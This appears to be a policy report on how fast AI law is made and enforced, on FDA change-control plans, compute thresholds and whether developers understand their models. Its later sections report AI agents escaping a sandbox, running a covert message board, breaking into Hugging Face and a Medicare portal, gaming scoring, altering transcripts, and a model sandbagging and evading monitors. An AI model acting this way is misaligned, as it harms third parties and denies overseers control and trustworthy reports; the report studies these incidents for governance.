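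The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that two days later the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from the company. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The duty did produce a report, but outsiders cannot tell whether it came on time.

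On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Up to early December, the only reported enforcement against model providers was questions and warnings, with no fines or recalls.

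Four months is not long for a regulator. Cornelißen says that before the Commission orders a restriction or recall, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The process is slow, but it also protects companies from rash decisions.

Politics may also slow enforcement. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Before the August powers began, researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use them firmly. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". If the Commission holds back because it fears American retaliation, faster procedures will not help, because the cause will be a lack of political will.

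### The ban on intimate imagery

The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also contained the EU's fastest piece of AI legislation so far, a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the Act's ninth prohibited practice.

The probable trigger for the ban was a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Omnibus was already before Parliament, but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports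 that Parliament introduced it in negotiations. The recitals refer to the widespread use of such systems since the EU adopted the AI Act, but do not name Grok.

The ban entered into force with the rest of the Omnibus in July and began to apply on 2 December 2026, between ten and eleven months after the Commission opened its investigation. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. If such systems were already a serious problem soon after the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, the public waited up to 30 months for the ban.

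The rule was also harder to write than a simple ban on nudification apps, because general image generators can produce the same pictures. William Fry explains that a provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that uses another provider's system breaks the rule only if it uses it to make the prohibited material.

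The ban passed quickly because a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament, the harm was easy to understand, and few politicians would want to defend the practice. This suggests that European legislators can pass a law within a year when they agree. The speed also meant that the ban took effect before its guidance was ready. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that the Commission would take comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

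Existing law partly covered the period before the ban. In January, the Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act. On the day the ban began, it used the act again to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

### China and the American states

China regulated generative AI much faster than the EU, though its first attempt did not last long. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules required providers to label synthetic content. Within months the agency was working on new rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

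Neuillé treats the first set of rules as an example of rapid obsolescence, because hardly anyone outside specialist circles used the term "deep synthesis" and the rules were too basic for a technology that had suddenly reached the public. This seems right about the term and the scope, but the labelling duty did not become obsolete as quickly, since the EU introduced a similar one in August 2026.

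The Chinese case shows that a state can replace an outdated rule in less than nine months. But it is a poor guide to how quickly a parliament could act, because an administrative agency wrote both sets of rules and did not have to win over an elected opposition.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) as states with safety laws for frontier models. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect just under a year later, on 1 January 2026. New York lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

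| Rule | Count starts | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2023 | 8.5 |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Investigation of X, January 2026 | December 2026 | 10 to 11 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
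| EU duties on general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 |
| EU fines for providers of those models | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 |

The counts start from different kinds of event, so only some rows are directly comparable. After ChatGPT's release, the EU took nearly four times as long as China to put duties on these systems, and about five times as long to back those duties with fines. The state counts would also be longer from an earlier start. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If the count starts when that bill was introduced in February 2024, California took nearly 23 months to get a frontier safety law.

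The legislature passed both bills within a single year, so the additional months came from the governor's objections. New York's legislature needed only about three months. Most of the remaining time went to Hochul's negotiations and the year that companies received to prepare. Both states also had narrower aims than the EU, whose Act covers uses of AI ranging from toys to border control, and in each state one party held both the governorship and the legislature.

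### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has produced many AI bills but no comprehensive AI law. In June 2026 Lori Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so they split it into 11 bills. Saxena reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that none had reached the House floor. The count of 11 is somewhat doubtful, because Saxena wrote both that all 11 cleared the Science Committee and that the sponsors sent the bills to different committees by subject.

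The FRONTIER Act, the most important proposal for frontier models, was not among them. It was introduced on 23 July and was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow".

Some of that slowness is procedural, because dividing one subject among eight committees takes time, even with sponsors from both parties. But the first bills cleared committee quickly, within about two months of the draft's release, then stopped at a stage that the House leadership controls. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson preferred that companies regulate themselves. Under House rules, a majority of members could have overruled him by using a petition to force a vote, although that also takes time. The bills seem to have stalled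 mainly because their supporters had neither the Speaker's agreement nor enough votes to proceed without it.

The executive branch can take binding action quickly when the law already gives an official the power to act. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that a legal technology company sued. The government acted within weeks, but without the debate that helps settle what a rule should cover and whether it is lawful.

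The November elections gave Democrats new majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027, a Republican Speaker can no longer keep AI bills from a vote.

Passing a law will still take more than a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats are four short. To override a veto from Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that is 67 senators, 11 more than they have, and 290 representatives, as many as 31 more than they have. The filibuster is a rule of procedure, but it works by raising the number of votes a bill needs, so faster debate would not make up the shortfall.

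According to the National Law Review, the Democrats are also divided over licensing, liability and taxation, and attention is likely to turn soon to the 2028 presidential campaign. Some of their disputes are about procedure. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would reduce their committees' authority. Without the panel, a broad AI bill may again have to pass through many committees.

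Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to find enough votes. After the election, she was rewriting it to require more incident reporting and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A stronger bill may unite the Democrats, but they would still need at least four Republican senators to pass it, and many more Republicans in both chambers if Trump vetoed it.

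## Rules for a system that changes after approval

Even a law that passes quickly has to deal with AI systems that change after approval. Normally an authority examines one version of a product, certifies it, and lets the maker sell copies. The test results apply to the copies because the copies match the tested version. A tablet on sale, for example, has the same active ingredient and dose as the tablets in the clinical trial. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on medical AI, points out that this approach assumes a product will stay the same for as long as people use it.

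### How an approved system can change

If a system keeps learning from its users, as some spam filters do, the authority's test results can go out of date within months. Asking the maker to report every change would not help much, because there may be thousands of tiny ones.

A developer decides when to update a language model, so a law can require it to report each update or repeat the tests. Deciding which updates matter is harder, because a company can replace a model's weights and keep the product's name. Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The company that obtained the approval may then not know how the model behaves.

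A system can also change while its weights stay the same. An assistant that could only write text can do new kinds of harm once someone connects it to an email or bank account. A model given more computing power for each answer may solve problems it failed in the authority's tests.

When AI helps build its successor, the approval of the existing version remains accurate, but customers may move to the next version sooner. The authority then has good evidence about a product that few people still use.

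### Locked algorithms in medicine

Medical regulators have the most experience with this problem. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat patients. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, the agency authorised its first device with machine learning in 1995 and had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026.

At first, the FDA approved "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time and do not change with use, according to Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*. A maker generally had to apply again to change one significantly. This kept the product identical to the one the agency had reviewed, but it also prevented the device from learning from the patients it was used on.

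Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described an "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. A regulator can authorise only the version that the maker submitted, which gives up much of the benefit of machine learning, or it can authorise an algorithm that adapts to new conditions and allow the sale of future versions that nobody has examined. Regulators rarely face this choice with drugs and ordinary devices.

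But Babic and colleagues also thought that the debate over locked and adaptive algorithms missed the main risks. One is covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases. A device trained mostly on younger patients may do worse when a hospital starts to treat more old people. Another is concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and the correct answer changes, for instance because a new drug alters the signs that come before a heart attack. Models can also be unstable, so that small differences in the data lead to very different results. All of these can affect a locked algorithm, since patients and hospitals change even when the software doesn't.

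They therefore wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes to the algorithm. The FDA's existing reporting system was poorly suited to this. *AEGIS* explains that the agency's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because this is not a reportable event.

Monitoring finds a fault only after the device has made mistakes with real patients, and even then the correct answer may be unclear. If an alarm warns that a patient is about to collapse, a nurse treats the patient, and no collapse follows, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. So monitoring seems a necessary addition to advance approval, but not a replacement for it.

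### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get certain future changes approved along with the device itself. The agency proposed these plans in April 2019. Congress added them to medical device law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, more than five and a half years after the proposal.

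According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second sets out the limits a new version must meet and how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The agency kept this structure in the current edition (2025).

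An invented example, similar to one of the FDA's, is an alarm for adult intensive-care units that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The original version detects 90% of patients who become unstable and gives a false alarm for 20% of those who remain stable. Too many false alarms can lead nurses to ignore real ones, so the maker wants to reduce them by retraining the model on more data.

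The plan allows up to two such updates a year. The maker has to test each one on 1,000 patients who became unstable and 4,000 who did not, from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The rate of false alarms must fall significantly below 20%. The detection rate may not be more than three percentage points worse than the original 90%, even after allowing for chance in the choice of patients. If s is the detection rate in the test and n is the number of unstable patients, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

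s − 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

and this has to be above 87%.

| Update | Detection rate | Lower end of interval | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 88.1% | 15% | The maker may install it |
| Second | 88.5% | 86.5% | 12% | It fails the detection limit |
| Third | 91% | 89.2% | 14% | It passes, but the maker wants to add a new claim |

The maker can install the first update without asking the FDA again. It records the test, changes the labelling and tells the hospitals. The second update has the fewest false alarms but might miss too many unstable patients. To sell it, the maker will probably need a new application.

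With the third update, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability several hours before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker has to apply for approval again, even though the update meets both limits, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and doctors might use a forecast differently from an alarm.

The limit compares every version with the original device. If it compared each version only with the previous one, six updates could each lose half a percentage point and all pass, leaving a device that detected 87%. Congress included a similar safeguard for competitors. Makers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the new one must match the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

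The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the government can seize the product or seek an injunction. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

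The FDA says it will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit what the automatic updates may change. This is probably as close as existing regulation comes to approving a system that learns in use.

### Use of the plans and generative models

Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found plans in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. The share may not have fallen, because the two counts cover different sets of authorisations. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, a research letter in JAMA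 Health Forum covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most makers had no plan, and called this a "missed opportunity".

Some makers may plan no significant changes, and others may not know what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that a plan can cover only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing them is often impossible with innovative AI devices. *AEGIS* reports that AI devices on the market are still generally locked. In practice, medical regulation has mostly dealt with self-learning systems by stopping them from learning after sale.

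Plans could work for some generative models. Suppose a company sells a language model that summarises hospital records. Its plan might require that each new version, when tested on 2,000 records, omit a known allergy from no more than 1% of summaries. If the company builds on another company's model, it also needs a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one has passed.

A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to cover with such a plan. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device has to stay within its intended use. The invented alarm can have a plan because everyone agrees on what it is for and what counts as a mistake. But people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and its developer often discovers what a new model can do only after training it. A plan broad enough to cover the next frontier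 model would probably be too vague to limit it.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. They need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a new one after any "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes do not count if the provider defined them in advance and included them in its technical documentation. A system that keeps learning can therefore remain legal without repeated assessments, as long as it changes only in the ways the provider described.

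The paper also finds that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write that it will "retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy", or set numerical limits like those for the invented alarm. This lack of specificity matters more in Europe because providers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance. In the United States, FDA staff read a device maker's plan and can ask for changes before authorising it.

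European makers of medical devices must also follow a separate device law, which has its own rules on significant changes. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, makers often sell static models because a new assessment is expensive and requires many documents. The proposed reform would add change plans to that law too.

If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, it stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The legislators said a significant change should mean much the same as a substantial modification. The exemption spares firms from having to redo old products, but gives them a reason not to improve them. A company with an old recruitment tool could stay exempt by leaving a known weakness in place, while a competitor that redesigned its tool to remove the weakness would have to meet the full requirements.

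### Compute thresholds

Legislators who wanted to cover frontier models had no accepted test of danger to write into law, so many chose a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

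A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. That is the main attraction of a compute threshold.

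But the threshold excludes computation at run time. The model in this example needs about 2 × N operations, or 200 billion, to produce each token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about 100 times as many. It may then solve much harder problems, although its training computation has not changed.

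Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a certain computer system, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

With 50 attempts this is about 92%. That assumes the attempts are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a model that looks weak in a single test may be dangerous if someone can afford to run it many times.

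Better training methods also weaken fixed thresholds, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation and stay below them. Cheaper chips, meanwhile, let more companies train models above the thresholds, including some that may be harmless by then.

A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without triggering rules based on computation. California counts the computation for fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model above, a third is 3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, which is 50,000 times less.

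The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, or add other indicators, without a new law. It does this through a delegated act, a type of rule that the legislators authorised it to write. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend to six. That is short compared with the 39 months that the AI Act took, although the Commission also needs time to prepare the change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not one. These powers make the threshold fairly durable, provided that the Commission notices when it stops working.

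California has less flexibility because its legislature has to pass any change to the law's definitions, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. Rules that are easy to change can also be easy to revoke. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

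Changing the training-compute threshold will not solve the problem of run-time computation, because users decide how much of it to use after training has ended. A regulator could instead test what a model can do with a large amount of run-time computation, but this would require tests that developers and regulators can trust.

### AI systems that do AI research

Any review schedule becomes harder to keep if AI speeds up the development of new AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI plays no part in the work. At level 3, it does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works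 without human involvement.

Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5.

The index is a prototype, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so errors in the models' ratings of their own contribution could distort the figures. The company says it plans to bring in independent evaluators. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Murdick led, found that evidence about automated AI research was too weak to measure or forecast its course and depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

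The figure of 26% also does not mean that research has become 26% faster. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts limit the total gain. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher finishes only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic added that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement when it had to choose goals for itself.

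Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough outside estimate, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. Both figures are much lower than the fourfold gain in the title. But later models may help more, and METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October.

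If a law requires a review every 12 months, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold between reviews. If AI made progress 1.55 times as fast, the capability would grow about 6.3-fold, and the regulator would have to review it about every eight months to keep growth between reviews at 3.3-fold. This probably overstates the effect, because AI research also depends on chips and experiments, which don't speed up in proportion to the staff's work. The seven-month figure may also already include some help from AI. But the right interval still depends on a speed-up that nobody outside the companies can measure well, so legislators who fix the interval in a statute are partly guessing.

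Innolitics calculated that review took an average of 150 days for AI devices cleared in 2025. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 2.3-fold in that time.

The effect of faster research depends on the kind of review. If a company can release new models between annual reviews, faster research lets more models reach the public unexamined. If every new model needs approval before release, faster research lengthens the queue, and the company bears the delay. This gives the company a reason to push for weaker rules, but the public does not receive unapproved models in the meantime.

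Requiring approval before release would not cover how companies use models internally, such as for AI research or in the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. The company's monitoring software checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. It also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. An inspector who visited once a year would depend heavily on the company's software to decide which cases to examine.

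## Whether developers understand their systems well enough to govern them

A regulator who relies on a company's monitoring software also relies on the company to understand its own models. But developers of frontier models admit that they understand them poorly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compared training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, trellis and water but not the plant's exact shape, and a developer likewise sets the conditions for training but does not design the mechanisms that produce the answers.

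A developer might understand at least four things about a model: how the company trained it, why it gives a particular output, what it can do, and what it is doing now in deployment. Developers know far more about some of these than others, so gaps in their understanding do not necessarily mean that nobody could govern self-learning systems.

### Training records

Developers know most about how their systems are trained. They can tell a regulator how much computation a model took or what kinds of text went into it. But they do not know everything that happened during training, because a large run produces far more material than people can read.

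In May 2026, for example, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks during training that they could not complete because they could not reach the files they needed. One agent left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody had planned. In August OpenAI reported that the research agents that built a new board in July had trained while the earlier one existed.

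That experience may have taught the model to look for such channels. Training records cannot show whether it did, because they contain what the model encountered, not what it learned. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested a more direct test, in which researchers would remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. Retraining a frontier model is very expensive, so developers could probably answer only a few questions this way.

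### Explaining an output

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although Amodei expected a dependable "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years.

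In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a newer method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The researchers wanted to know which words a given list made the model more likely to use, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they calculated

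J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the result at the end. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts, so that it would reflect what the model generally does with a pattern and not its role in one particular text. To read a layer, they multiply its numbers by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

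They then tested whether these words influenced the answer. In one experiment, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model's processing, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern had helped produce the answer.

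The lens can also reveal misconduct. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which the company asked a model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

But the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Much of what a model does therefore bypasses the part the lens can read. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. An inspector who finds "manipulation" has good reason to investigate,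 but finding nothing suspicious does not show that the model is safe.

### Capabilities

A developer can test what a model can do without knowing how it does it. If the model completes a task, it has the ability, at least under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with more computing power or more attempts.

Cooperation between agents is another reason tests can underestimate ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others. A developer who tests one agent at a time would not measure the effects of this cooperation.

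Developers also cannot safely infer one ability from another. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture.

Even so, developers can act on uncertain results. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some findings are also specific. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

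### Monitoring models at work

Developers monitor a deployed model by recording its actions and, where they can, its chain of thought, the text that many models write as they work through a problem. Software then searches these records for signs of misconduct. The chain of thought is much easier to read than the model's internal activity because it is in ordinary language, but a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down.

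OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

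OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder for monitors to read, although monitors that also examine actions would be less affected. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external uses in which Astra operates tools, and it wants auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

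Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Researchers had anticipated the problem. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI employees co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

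### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face shows how late a developer can learn what its own agents are doing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the public internet. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

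| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have found a way onto the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices the message board and some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
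| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, and tells Hugging Face |
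| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) describes an attack in some detail, but the company did not know which model had carried it out or who was responsible. Its staff had used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, so they could establish what the attacker did without access to the model.

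OpenAI made the connection only after another security alert on 19 July about activity on its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and 55 since agents first gained the forbidden internet access in May.

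OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Flaws in the evaluation had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already generate the required answers, but they expected the software to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

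This explains fairly well why the agents acted as they did, without a full account of the models' internal workings. But the explanation depended on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' chains of thought, and investigators will have less evidence if future models reveal less in that text. The transcripts were also not completely reliable, because agents had made small alterations in places to what about 7% of them showed.

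METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the May incidents and the company's own response, and could remove non-public information from the published account. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

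Better communication between OpenAI's staff would probably have helped the company more than better interpretability. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it again in June, yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its commercial products already had an automatic review system that could have warned it, but OpenAI had not been using that system in these evaluations. When the company later ran the system on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

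### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review after July uncovered an earlier break-in at a government website. An internal agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June, while its *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts it in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

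OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

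OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. These delays are separate problems that people often confuse. Better monitoring could have shortened the first, and a legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the second without any advance in science.

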